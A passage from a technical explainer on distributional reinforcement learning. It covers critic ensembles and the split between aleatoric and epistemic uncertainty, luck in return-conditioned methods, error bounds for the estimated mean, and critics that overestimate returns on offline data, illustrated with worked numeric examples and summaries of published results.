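The aleatoric term settles close to the risky action's true variance of 729, while the epistemic term falls almost to zero. After ten records with no loss, this calculation still allows for one and gives an expected return of 12.5. The critic fitted to the same ten records has a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.

The calculation requires a starting assumption about which loss probabilities are plausible, and it is simple only because there are two possible outcomes. An exact version is infeasible for a neural network with millions of weights.

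### Ensembles of distributional critics

The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of critics that start from different random weights and often learn from different random subsets of the data. Each critic represents one possible environment. The spread within each critic's distribution estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between critics estimates the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of scalar critics can estimate only the epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, treats the variation among an ensemble's Q-values as epistemic uncertainty about each action, which an offline method can use for pessimism.

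With distributional critics, there is more than one way to measure disagreement. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use a split that they credit to Clements and colleagues, which works quantile by quantile:

- Epistemic: take the variance across critics of each quantile, then average over the quantiles.
- Aleatoric: average each quantile across critics, then take the variance of the resulting distribution.

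These two terms have the same sum as those in the law of total variance above, but they can divide it very differently. Suppose one critic's subset of the data contained no losses, so it predicts a return of 20 with certainty, while a second critic has learned the true return distribution of the risky action.

| Split | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within critics, disagreement about means | 364.5 | 20.25 | 384.75 |
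| Quantile by quantile | 182.25 | 202.5 | 384.75 |

The first split counts only the critics' disagreement about the mean, which one predicts to be 20 and the other 11. The second also counts their disagreement about the worst 10% of outcomes, where one predicts 20 and the other −70. The first split is the relevant one for an agent that maximises the mean, but the second is more useful if the agent must avoid large losses.

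*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead averages the Wasserstein distance between each pair of distributions in the ensemble. This also detects disagreement that comparing means would miss. If one critic predicts a return of 11 with certainty and another predicts the risky action's true distribution, both predictions have a mean of 11, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 16.2.

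### Where the separation fails

An ensemble can't reveal a gap in the data that all its members share. If all ten records of the risky action show a return of 20, so does every subset of them. Every critic can then fit its subset perfectly by predicting 20 with certainty, and if they all do, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. Critics with different starting weights may still disagree somewhat about actions with no records, but there is no reason to expect them to disagree about an action with ten identical results.

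A related weakness is that critics can agree and still be wrong. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the distance between the critics' predictions and the training target to their measure of epistemic uncertainty. This detects a shared error that training has not yet corrected, but it would not help with the ten records, because the target there is also 20.

Critics can also become too similar during training. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which applies an ensemble of IQN critics to electricity networks, prevents this by adding a penalty that pushes their mean predictions apart. How much the critics disagree then depends partly on the strength of the penalty as well as on the data.

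Disagreement among critics can also reflect chance. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), a method for training several agents together, acknowledges that the variation in its ensemble mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and cites evidence that such variation can be used to detect states where researchers have added noise. Some mixing is unavoidable because the variance of an average over n records is the variance of one return divided by n. With ten records of each action, critics will therefore tend to disagree more about the risky action than about one whose returns vary less.

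The spread of a single critic's predicted returns can also be misleading. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared predicted return distributions with real ones in three simplified Atari games. Across 33 training runs, the agents learned by playing, using QR-DQN, C51 or IQN. Prasad saved the game at selected states, then restarted it 2,000 times for each of the agent's two highest-rated actions to obtain the true distribution of returns.

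Prasad looked for trade-offs in risk, where neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. The measure was the Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions minus the difference between their means. For the safe and risky actions, this gives 17 − 1 = 16. For guaranteed returns of 10 and 11, it gives 0, because the second is better at every quantile.

Among the 2% of states where the agents predicted the largest trade-offs, the restarts refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and algorithm. They refuted 79% of QR-DQN's predictions overall, and 81% when Prasad shuffled each agent's predictions randomly among its states, so the agents did no better than chance at locating real trade-offs. In some Breakout states the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 restarts gave exactly the same return, yet the critic predicted two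 wide, crossing distributions.

QR-DQN can still learn aleatoric uncertainty when it is large and visible. Prasad also built a corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward and a gamble with the same mean, and can see the size of every gamble. There the test confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, and their predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.92 with the true sizes.

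In the ordinary games, much of the predicted spread seems to come from training. When Prasad retrained the same agent with different random seeds, a large predicted trade-off typically reappeared at only about 4% of its original size. Averaging five critics helped somewhat, but the restarts still refuted 57% to 98% of the largest predicted trade-offs. Prasad tested differences between pairs of actions, not the total spread, and none of the agents learned offline. But most offline actor-critic training also bootstraps towards the predictions of a changing policy, which is the suspected cause.

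### Benchmarks without chance

If rewards, transitions and the policy are deterministic, only one future can follow a given state and action. The true return distribution is then a single point at the Q-value, and a scalar critic can represent it completely. A distributional critic may still score higher on such a task, but the gain can't come from modelling randomness in the environment.

This applies to most tasks researchers use to compare offline methods. Park and colleagues list which tasks in OGBench and in two parts of D4RL have random dynamics. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes D4RL's continuous control tasks in general as deterministic or nearly so.

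| Tasks | Random dynamics? |
|---|---|
| D4RL: robot locomotion | No, or almost none |
| D4RL: AntMaze, Kitchen | No |
| OGBench: HumanoidMaze, AntSoccer, Cube, Scene, Puzzle | No |
| OGBench: PointMaze, AntMaze | Only in the teleport mazes |
| OGBench: Powderworld (drawing with simulated powders) | Yes |
| DQN Replay Dataset: Atari | Yes, through randomly repeated actions |

Paster and colleagues also count Atari games as nearly deterministic, which is true of the games themselves, without the randomly repeated actions.

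Recorded returns can vary a great deal even on a deterministic task. The "medium-expert" locomotion datasets in *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) combine equal amounts of expert and mediocre behaviour, so similar states can precede very different returns. In the maze data, the controller's actions depend on which waypoints it has already reached, so the same position can lead to different routes. A critic trained on complete recorded returns would predict this variety, but one that bootstraps with actions from the learned policy should not, unless that policy is itself random.

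Many offline methods train stochastic policies, so the true return distribution has some spread even when the environment's dynamics are deterministic. That spread comes from the agent's own later choices and would vanish if the agent always took the same action in each state, so it isn't evidence of danger in the environment. The source of the variance also matters for methods that use it in training. For example, Dong and colleagues give more weight to transitions with a high estimated return variance. They attribute this variance to noise in the environment's transitions, but on a deterministic task it must have another source.

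One of Prasad's tests shows how large a spurious spread can be. A publicly available QR-DQN agent for the full Atari version of Breakout was trained without randomly repeated actions, so its predicted spread could not have come from chance in the game. In the states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the predictions averaged 0.184, while the trade-offs measured by restarting the game averaged 0.000, even though the restarts included random repeats.

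### When luck looks like skill

When outcomes are random, learning from individual returns can favour actions that were merely lucky. Return-conditioned methods such as the Decision Transformer are especially prone to this. They train a network, without a critic, to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed, then choose actions by giving the network a high return as input.

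Suppose the safe and risky actions are equally common in the data. Every record with a return of 20 contains the risky action, so a policy conditioned on a return of 20 always chooses the risky action and has an average return of 11.

In that case the risky action happens to be the better one, but Paster and colleagues give an example where the method does harm. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third is also a gamble but never returns exactly 1. If the data contain all three equally often, one third of the records with a return of 1 come from the bad gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17. More data would not help, because the network has already learned the correct proportions.

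Selecting only the successful gambles leaves out the failures, so the gamble always wins in the selected records. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves the requested result only if selecting records by that result leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Returns meet this condition in deterministic environments but often not in random ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a related proof that return-conditioned methods find the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly deterministic dynamics.

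Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER, which replaces the observed return with an average that removes the luck:

1. Sort the recorded runs into clusters. A second network tries to predict each next state with the help of the cluster label, and training adjusts the clusters so that the label doesn't help. The clusters then reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was.
2. Calculate the average return in each cluster.
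3. Train the policy to predict actions from the state and this average.

In the gambling example, the clusters would separate the three actions, and only the safe action would have an average return of 1. ESPER achieved the maximum score of 1.0 there, against −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a score of 1 means winning every time, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. These results come from only three runs each, and the authors caution that training the two networks against each other can be sensitive to the settings used.

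CQL, which uses a scalar critic, also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, and it scored 0.70 on 2048. A critic averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes before the agent compares actions, so the agent can avoid this mistake without the full return distribution.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that the harm comes from how a method defines success. Suppose the risky action's loss were 90 instead of 70, which lowers its mean to 9. If success means a return above 15, a policy that imitates successes always takes the risky action and averages 9, less than the data's average of 9.5. Russo's alternative scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The safe action then succeeds 91% of the time and the risky one 90%.

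Russo proves that exactly imitating successes, defined this way, never makes the policy worse, but the improvement can be tiny. In this example the policy would choose the safe action 50.25% of the time, which raises the average from 9.5 to about 9.5025. Moderate thresholds can sometimes improve the policy much faster, but very high ones favour actions with volatile returns.

OGBench's teleport mazes test for the same mistake. An agent that enters a teleporter comes out at one of three exits, chosen at random. One exit is a dead end, so the data contain both lucky shortcuts and failures. Park and colleagues tested two methods that assume deterministic dynamics, quasimetric RL and HIQL. When the agent was a simple moving point, quasimetric RL's success rate was 86% in a maze of the same size without teleporters and 4% in the teleport maze. HIQL's success rate was 58% without teleporters and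 18% with them.

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang et al., 2026) proposes a planner for such cases. It finds states where the next few steps are hard to predict and uses them as landmarks on a map. It excludes a move to a landmark if any recorded run went from there to a place with no route to the goal. This is stricter than averaging, because a single dead end excludes a teleporter, however much time the other two exits would save.

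## If only the average return matters, why could the rest of the distribution help?

An agent that chooses actions by their mean return benefits from learning the whole distribution only if doing so makes its estimate of the mean more accurate. In simple settings, a distributional learner and an ordinary one arrive at exactly the same means. Their estimates can differ when the loss function gives noisy data less weight than squared error does, or when a neural network learns its own features.

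### When both methods learn the same means

*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* compares a learner that stores a Q-value for every state and action with one that stores a return distribution for each. The means of the distributions initially equal the Q-values. Both learners receive the same steps in the same order and apply matching versions of the same update.

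Suppose the current Q-value is 5, the target has a mean of 11, and the learning rate is 0.1. The ordinary learner moves to 5 + 0.1 × (11 − 5) = 5.6. The distributional learner mixes 90% of its old distribution with 10% of the target distribution. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' means, so the new mean is also 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6. This holds whether the target is a certain 11 or the risky action's mixture of 20 and −70.

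C51's projection preserves the mean as long as the grid covers every possible target, so the two learners still have equal means after every update. If they act on those means, they choose the same actions. Their estimates also vary equally from run to run. In this setting, then, neither less variable predictions nor better action choices can explain the success of distributional learning.

The match also holds for linear critics, whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. For these critics, it requires an evenly spaced grid, predicted probabilities that sum to 1, and an update that acts on cumulative probabilities (the probability, for each grid value, that the return is no higher than that value). The mean is a linear function of the cumulative probabilities, so moving all of them a tenth of the way to their targets moves the mean a tenth of the way to its target. The match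 can fail if the update follows the gradient for each separate probability, or if the critic uses a nonlinear function such as C51's softmax.

Where the methods differed, the distributional one was often worse. The paper tested linear critics on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link pendulum. A linear version of DQN learned faster than the distributional versions on both tasks. On CartPole, it also still worked when the number of features was cut from 624 to 80, while the distributional critics did poorly. The set-up may explain some of the gap, since one of the distributional methods started with predictions that didn't sum to 1.

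These results don't cover quantile regression, which doesn't preserve the mean. They also don't cover maximum-likelihood fits in which many states share parameters.

### Giving noisy outcomes less weight

A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the distribution that makes the observed data most probable. If every state has its own unrestricted distribution, the best fit matches the observed frequencies, so its mean is the ordinary average of the observed returns. When states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, the mean can differ from that average because the fit has to balance the data from one state against the data from another.

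For example, suppose two groups of 100 samples share the same unknown mean, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. The plain average of all 200 samples has a standard error of

√(100 × 1² + 100 × 10²) / 200 ≈ 0.50

Weighting each sample by the inverse of its variance gives

1 / √(100/1² + 100/10²) ≈ 0.10

The plain average is about five times less accurate and would need roughly 5,100 samples to be equally accurate. Even discarding the noisy group would be better, since that would also give a standard error of 0.10.

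Maximum likelihood produces this weighting automatically. If y follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

Dividing the squared error by the variance makes noisy samples count for less. The log σ term stops the model from predicting a huge variance everywhere. Ordinary squared error is the special case in which σ is the same for all samples.

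The weighting can also do harm. If the two groups have true means of 10 and 12 but the model forces them to share one mean, the plain average is 11, while the likelihood fit is about 10.02 because it gives the noisy group almost no weight. And if ten records of the risky action all happen to show 20, their fitted variance is zero, so a fit that gives more weight to low-variance data will weight these lucky records most heavily.

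### How quickly the error can shrink

Two papers turn this intuition into guarantees for offline learning. They measure costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and scale the total cost of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, P-DISCO, works as follows:

1. For each policy, take every candidate critic and build targets by adding the recorded cost to a random draw from the critic's distribution for the next state.
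2. Keep the critics that fit their own targets almost as well as the best available fit.
3. Give the policy the highest mean cost that any remaining critic predicts for it. This is the pessimistic step.
4. Return the policy whose pessimistic cost is lowest.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̂) − V(π̃) ≤ 9H√(C × V(π̃) × β/N) + 30H²Cβ/N

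This is a small-loss bound, also called a first-order bound, because it tightens when the mean cost V(π̃) is small. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, replace the mean with the variance, which makes the bound second-order. Up to a constant factor,

V(π̂) − V(π̃) ≤ H√(C × Var(Z(π̃)) × β/N) + H^2.5 × Cβ/N

The symbols have these meanings:

- π̂ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and π̃ is the comparator, which can be any policy in the set it searches.
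- V is a policy's mean total cost, and Var(Z(π̃)) is the variance of the comparator's total cost.
- H is the number of steps in an episode, and N is the number of recorded transitions for each step.
- C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the comparator goes there and how often the dataset does.
- β is log(H × number of policies × number of candidate critics / δ), so it grows slowly with the size of the search.

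When the comparator's cost varies, the square-root term dominates for large N, and the error shrinks like 1/√N. When the variance is zero, this term vanishes and the error shrinks like 1/N, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as much data instead of 100 times.

The improvement rests on an inequality between two distributions p and q on the range from 0 to 1. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

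|mean of p − mean of q| ≤ 6σh + 8h²

where σ is the standard deviation of p, and h is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Maximum likelihood on n samples brings h² down to about β/n. Suppose β = 10. With 10,000 samples, the bound on the error in the mean is about 0.10 if σ is 0.5, but 0.008 if σ is 0. With a million samples it is about 0.01 in the noisy case and 0.00008 in the noiseless one. P-DISCO's bound applies this kind of inequality at every step of the episode, and uses C to convert errors on the recorded data into errors along the comparator's path.

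A cost between 0 and 1 has a variance no greater than its mean, so the second-order bound implies a small-loss bound with a somewhat larger constant. The second-order bound can also be much tighter. For example, a policy that always costs 0.5 has zero variance but a mean well above zero, so only the second-order bound gives it the faster rate.

These formulas are a better guide to how errors scale than to how large they are. With H = 10, C = 2, V(π̃) = 0.01, a million transitions per step and β = 20, the small-loss bound permits an excess cost of 0.18, eighteen times the comparator's own cost. At 95% confidence, that value of β allows for only about 2.4 million combinations of policy and critic.

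### What the bounds assume

The most demanding assumption is distributional Bellman completeness. It requires that applying the distributional Bellman update to any candidate critic, for any policy in the search, produces another candidate. This is much harder to satisfy than the ordinary version, which concerns only means, because the update can change a distribution's shape. For example, the candidates might predict only bell curves. If a state can lead to either of two others, the update mixes their bell curves, and the result can have two peaks, which no candidate can represent.

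Adding the missing distribution doesn't fully solve the problem, because its own updates must then be candidates too. Wang and colleagues point out that the proof still works if a second, larger set contains all the updated distributions. They also show that completeness can hold if the costs lie on a fixed grid and the problem is low-rank, meaning that a limited number of unknown features determine the transition probabilities.

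Both 2024 papers argue that the practical success of distributional methods suggests the assumption is not too restrictive. This is weak evidence, because the methods might succeed for reasons unrelated to these bounds. C51 works well even though it violates the assumption whenever a target falls between two points of its grid.

Single-policy coverage is milder because the dataset must contain only the states and actions that the comparator visits, not those of every other policy. C can still be large. Suppose a state is as common in the dataset as under the comparator, but the comparator always takes an action there that the dataset contains only 1% of the time. C is then at least 100, and the algorithm needs 100 times as much data for the same bound. Long episodes make this worse. If the behaviour policy agrees with the comparator 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, and one deviation takes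 it off the comparator's path for good, C reaches about 194. If the comparator ever takes an action with no records in the dataset, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The proofs also assume that the samples at each step are independent, but records from the same episode depend on each other. Nobody has an efficient way to run P-DISCO, because searching the set of remaining critics is NP-hard even with a small table of states. The pessimistic algorithms that people use in practice therefore work differently.

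### Cross-entropy on a single number

A critic doesn't need to predict a distribution to get the small-loss rate. It can predict one number ŷ, the mean cost, and train with the binary cross-entropy loss:

−y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

The target y can be any number from 0 to 1, and the average loss is still smallest when ŷ is the mean of y. The slope of the loss is (ŷ − y) / (ŷ(1 − ŷ)). The numerator is the slope of squared error, apart from a factor of 2, and the denominator is the largest variance that a cost with mean ŷ can have. An error therefore gets a weight of 4 when the predicted cost is 0.5, and about 101 when it is 0.01. This is a rough form of inverse-variance weighting that doesn't require estimating the variance.

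Wang and colleagues give an example, credited to Foster and Krishnamurthy, where this weighting matters. In the version with 10,000 records, each record shows the cost of both available actions. In the common situation, action A costs 1 with probability 1 in 80,000 and otherwise nothing, while action B always costs 0.00125. In the rare situation, which comes up once in 10,000 times, A costs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

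The learner must choose between two predictors. One is correct. The other is wrong about A, predicting a cost of 0.0025 in the common situation and 0 in the rare one. There is a 16% chance that the rare situation appears exactly once, with a cost of 0 for A, and that A never costs anything in the common situation. The predictors' total losses for action A are then:

| Loss | Correct predictor | Wrong predictor |
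|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 25.0 |

Squared error selects the wrong predictor because one noisy record outweighs 9,999 low-noise ones. The agent then chooses B in the common situation and incurs a penalty 100 times as large as it would with A. Cross-entropy selects the correct predictor by a wide margin.

For offline learning, the same paper proves a bound of the same form as the 2023 small-loss bound for a pessimistic algorithm with a scalar critic and cross-entropy, assuming only the ordinary version of Bellman completeness. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a small-cost bound for fitted Q-iteration, a more practical method that repeatedly fits a critic to targets computed from the previous fit. However, that bound requires the data to cover every policy, not just the comparator.

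The rates in the survey by Wang and colleagues are:

| What the critic learns | Worst case | Best policy costs almost nothing | Best policy's cost barely varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, squared error | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Mean, cross-entropy | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Distribution, maximum likelihood | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

Learning the distribution differs from training a scalar critic with cross-entropy only in the last column. Cross-entropy can't adapt there because it gives a guaranteed cost of 0.5 the same low weight as a coin flip between costs of 0 and 1.

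The proof for that column is less decisive than the table suggests. It uses one action that always costs 0.5 and another that costs 0 or 1, with a mean slightly above 0.5. At least a quarter of the time, an unlucky sample makes the two actions' cross-entropy estimates equal, so the agent may take the worse one. But when an action's costs are all 0 or 1, fitting their distribution by maximum likelihood is the same calculation as minimising cross-entropy, so the same sample would produce the same error. The proof also concerns a learner that acts on its best fit alone. A pessimistic learner would avoid the noisy action with either loss, provided the true mean was still among the values it treated as plausible.

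Other methods give variance-dependent bounds without learning the full distribution. Many earlier proofs weight squared errors by an estimated variance, although Wang and colleagues note that this is hard to extend beyond linear critics. For one-step decisions, the survey cites a result by Pacchiano that uses modified least squares and assumes only that the candidates include the correct mean.

The slow rate for squared error also depends on noise in the problem. If a one-step problem has no randomness and the learner chooses from a finite list of predictors, the correct predictor has zero squared error. A single contradicting record rules out a wrong one, and a predictor that is wrong in 1% of situations would agree with all of 1,000 records with a probability of only 0.00004. Squared error then achieves the 1/n rate as well. Most D4RL and OGBench tasks have deterministic dynamics, so these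 bounds are a doubtful explanation for gains there.

### Tests on one-step decisions

Because P-DISCO is impractical, the papers' experiments used related algorithms on contextual bandits, where each episode ends after the agent sees a situation, picks one action and receives a cost. These one-step episodes involve no bootstrapping, and the agents learned by acting rather than from a fixed dataset.

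All three tasks used real data. In the first, the agent guessed a house price from 100 options. A guess that was too high had the maximum cost of 1, and any other guess had a cost of 1 minus the guess. In the second, the agent guessed the risk level of a life insurance customer. In the third, it classified images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, with a cost of 0.5 for an almost correct label and 1 for a badly wrong one.

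In the 2023 tests, Wang and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times. Their distributional method had a lower average cost than SquareCB, which uses squared error, on every task. It also beat FastCB, which trains a scalar prediction with cross-entropy and has a bound of the same form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory can't fully explain the gain over FastCB.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared a different distributional method, DistUCB, with its squared-error counterpart, RegCB. The average costs over the last 100 episodes were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

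| Task | RegCB | DistUCB |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.676 (0.038) | 0.640 (0.037) |
| Life insurance | 0.278 (0.055) | 0.236 (0.054) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.854 (0.053) | 0.823 (0.060) |

DistUCB did better each time, but every gap is smaller than the standard errors, and there were only three runs. The comparison also includes no scalar method trained with cross-entropy, so it can't separate the effect of modelling the distribution from that of dropping squared error. The 2023 comparison with FastCB is more relevant evidence that the distribution itself can help.

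### Quantiles as estimators of the mean

Quantile learning can improve the estimated mean even in a table, where no parameters are shared. Estimating a mean by averaging quantiles dates back to at least 1920, and it works well for many distributions in which a few extreme values can distort the ordinary average.

Rowland and colleagues compared quantile learning with temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard update for a table of mean returns, for estimating the mean returns of a fixed policy. They used nine small environments that combined three kinds of transitions with three kinds of rewards. Each method made 1,000 updates with its best learning rate, and they repeated every run 1,000 times. Quantile learning with 128 quantiles had a lower mean squared error where rewards had the heaviest tails and where only the transitions were random. It was also less affected by a learning rate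 that was too high. TD learning was far more accurate in the fully deterministic environment.

The size of the updates helps explain both results. With a learning rate of 0.1, TD learning lowers an estimate of 11 by 8.1 when the risky action returns −70. A quantile update moves a prediction by at most the learning rate, which limits the effect of outliers but makes learning slow when there are none. Suppose the return is always 10 and both methods start at 0 with a learning rate of 1. TD learning reaches 10 in one update. The median estimate rises by 0.5 at a time, so it takes 20 updates and then keeps moving past 10 and back.

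The stability may come with bias, as with the four quantiles that gave a mean of 20 instead of 11 for the risky action. Wang and colleagues add that smaller, steadier updates may explain more stable training but don't by themselves prove that the agent makes better decisions from limited data.

Quantile learning should therefore help most on tasks with random outcomes, such as Atari with repeated actions. These tests used data from the policy being evaluated, so they didn't include the out-of-distribution actions that an offline learner also has to handle.

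### Better features

Predicting the distribution may also train a better network. The early layers of a critic turn the raw state into features, and the last layer turns the features into predictions. A scalar critic learns only from the error in its predicted mean. If one state always leads to a return of 11 and another leads to the risky action's mixture of 20 and −70, which also averages 11, the scalar critic can treat them as the same state without predicting either mean less accurately. A distributional critic must learn features that distinguish them, which could help later if a change of policy makes their means diverge.

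*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* offers some evidence for this. When the researchers replaced the fixed features with a small neural network that learned its own, C51 generally did better than DQN on CartPole, although both eventually reached the same score. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to better learning in the early layers and to C51's softmax. But the researchers also switched to the Adam optimiser for the CartPole experiment with networks, because DQN often diverged without it, so the features weren't the only change.

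Another distributional method in the same tests, S51, had no softmax and minimised the Cramér distance instead of cross-entropy. It did worse than C51 on CartPole and much worse on Acrobot, which suggests that predicting a distribution is not enough by itself to produce good features.

The paper also cites work by Imani and White, who found that a distributional loss gave more accurate predictions than squared error even with fixed features, so better features can't explain that result. Better features also can't explain much of a gain on a fully deterministic task once training has converged, because the true return distribution is then a single point. The softmax and the cross-entropy loss could still cause a gain on such a task, and a critic can use both while learning only the mean.

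## What goes wrong when a return distribution is fitted to a fixed dataset?

Like a scalar critic, a distributional critic can badly overestimate the returns of actions missing from the data. It also has to estimate the tails of each distribution, where data is usually scarcest. Even when the critic only has to predict a fixed policy's returns, its accuracy depends on how well the data covers the states and actions that the policy visits, and on whether the critic learns from recorded returns or from its own predictions.

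### Returns that the data doesn't support

Ma and colleagues compared several critics' predictions with measured returns on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. One critic belonged to ORAAC, a risk-averse offline method that combines a distributional critic with imitation, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. They ran the learned policy 100 times from each of ten starting states and compared the average return with the critic's Q-value:

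| Dataset | Measured return | ORAAC's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 245.2 | 302.2 |
| Mixed | 118.2 | 770,000 |
| Medium-expert | 68.2 | 322.2 |

The medium data comes from a partly trained agent, and the mixed data is everything that agent experienced during its training. If γ is 0.99, a return of 770,000 would require an average reward of 7,700 per step, whereas the measured return corresponds to about 1.2 per step.

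Learning the whole return distribution doesn't prevent overestimation of unseen actions, because bootstrapping passes the error on at every quantile. If all the predicted quantiles for an unseen next action are 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, all the quantiles of the target are 9.9 too high. *SMAC* (2026), which presents an actor-critic method for moving from offline to online training, describes how this can create a feedback loop in which the inflated target raises the critic's predictions, which can lead the policy to choose the overestimated actions more often.

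Steady errors alone are unlikely to produce a prediction of 770,000, because with γ = 0.99 each round would have to add an error of about 7,700. The errors may instead have grown along with the predictions. Suppose that raising the prediction for a recorded action by 1 also raises the network's prediction for an unseen next action by 1.05, because the two predictions share features. Each round then multiplies the overestimate by 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, and an initial error of 1 reaches 770,000 after about 350 rounds. C51 would have capped the prediction at the top of its fixed range, but a quantile critic has no such cap.

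The size of the overestimate is a poor guide to how good the policy is. On the mixed data, ORAAC's policy earned 118.2, slightly less than CQL's 124.5 and the 127.1 earned by CODAC, the conservative distributional method that Ma and colleagues proposed. On the medium-expert data, ORAAC's overestimate was far smaller, but its policy earned 68.2 while the other two earned about 370. A policy depends on how the critic ranks actions, and an error that raises every action's value equally doesn't change the ranking. ORAAC's imitation also limits how much its critic's mistakes can affect the policy.

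An agent that needs the distribution to judge risk is less protected because it also relies on the predicted values. On versions of these tasks with random penalties for damage to the robot, ORAAC's critic also overestimated the 10% CVaR, so its predicted worst outcomes could not serve as a warning.

Newer critics still overestimate returns. In *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two flow-based critics, which turn random noise into samples of the return, on an OGBench puzzle. They took 128 recorded state-action pairs and replaced each action with blends of itself and a random action, at six levels from fully recorded to fully random. They measured the true return of each blend by running 64 episodes. The overestimates averaged 38% of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recorded returns for their critic, and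 34% for Value Flows, the method of Dong and colleagues. Their critic still led to the better policy, which solved the puzzle 49% of the time, compared with 28% for Value Flows.

Two warning signs rose with the prediction error across the six levels: disagreement between two critics (rank correlation 0.94) and the share of predicted probability above the 95th percentile of recorded returns (0.89). These correlations rest on only six points, and 0.94 means the two rankings matched except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The second sign is available only with a distributional critic. It could also raise a false alarm, since a policy that improves on the data should earn returns above most of those recorded.

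### Fewer records in the tails

Plenty of data for an action doesn't make every part of its return distribution equally accurate. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the error in an estimated quantile after one distributional Bellman update. With a large number N of records of the same state and action, the error is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of at most

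√(τ(1 − τ)/N) / f(q_τ)

Here q_τ is the true quantile at level τ, and f(q_τ) is the probability density there, which measures how tightly returns are packed around it. The numerator, √(τ(1 − τ)/N), is the standard deviation of the share of N sampled returns that falls below the true quantile. This share averages τ. Dividing by the density converts the error in probability into an error in the return. The error is larger where returns are sparse, because the estimate must shift further to include one more percent of them.

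For returns that follow a standard normal distribution, the formula gives:

| Quantity | Density | Standard error with 100 records | Records for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 0.10 | 100 |
| Median | 0.399 | 0.13 | 160 |
| 5% quantile | 0.103 | 0.21 | 450 |
| 1% quantile | 0.027 | 0.37 | 1,400 |

Estimating the 1% quantile takes about 14 times as much data as estimating the mean to the same accuracy. Iwaki and Osogami conclude that pessimism should be stronger in the tails.

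This holds only when the density thins out towards the ends. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error with 100 records is 0.05 at the median but only 0.01 at the 1% quantile. The formula also assumes a smooth distribution, so it doesn't apply to the risky action, which has only two possible returns. With 100 records of that action, the estimated 5% quantile is −70, the correct value, if at least five records show the loss, which happens 97.6% of the time. Otherwise the estimate is 20.

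Iwaki and Osogami also prove a bound for limited data, but it is of little use far out in the tail. For a single state and action with standard normal returns and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the bound needs at least 18 records to apply at the median and about 856,000 at the 1% quantile.

In practice N is often tiny, because it is the number of records of one particular state and action, and a robot with continuous joint angles almost never repeats a state exactly. The network has to generalise from similar states, which the formula doesn't cover.

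The true sampling error in one update can also be smaller than the formula allows, because each record contributes the critic's whole predicted distribution for the next state instead of a single random return. If every record of an action has the same reward and next state, all the targets are identical and the sampling error is zero. The target can still be badly wrong, because any error in the critic's prediction for the next state carries over to it.

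### Predicting the returns of a fixed policy

Much of the overestimation comes from choosing actions whose predicted returns are too high. Off-policy evaluation avoids this choice because it estimates the returns of a given target policy, using data that a different policy collected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is strictly easier than finding a good policy, since the data only has to cover the states and actions that the target policy visits.

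Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, estimate the whole return distribution this way. For episodes with H steps, their method works backwards:

1. Fit a model to the recorded rewards at the last step.
2. Move back one step. For each record, draw the next action from the target policy, draw a return for it from the model just fitted, and add the recorded reward.
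3. Fit a new model to these sums by maximum likelihood.
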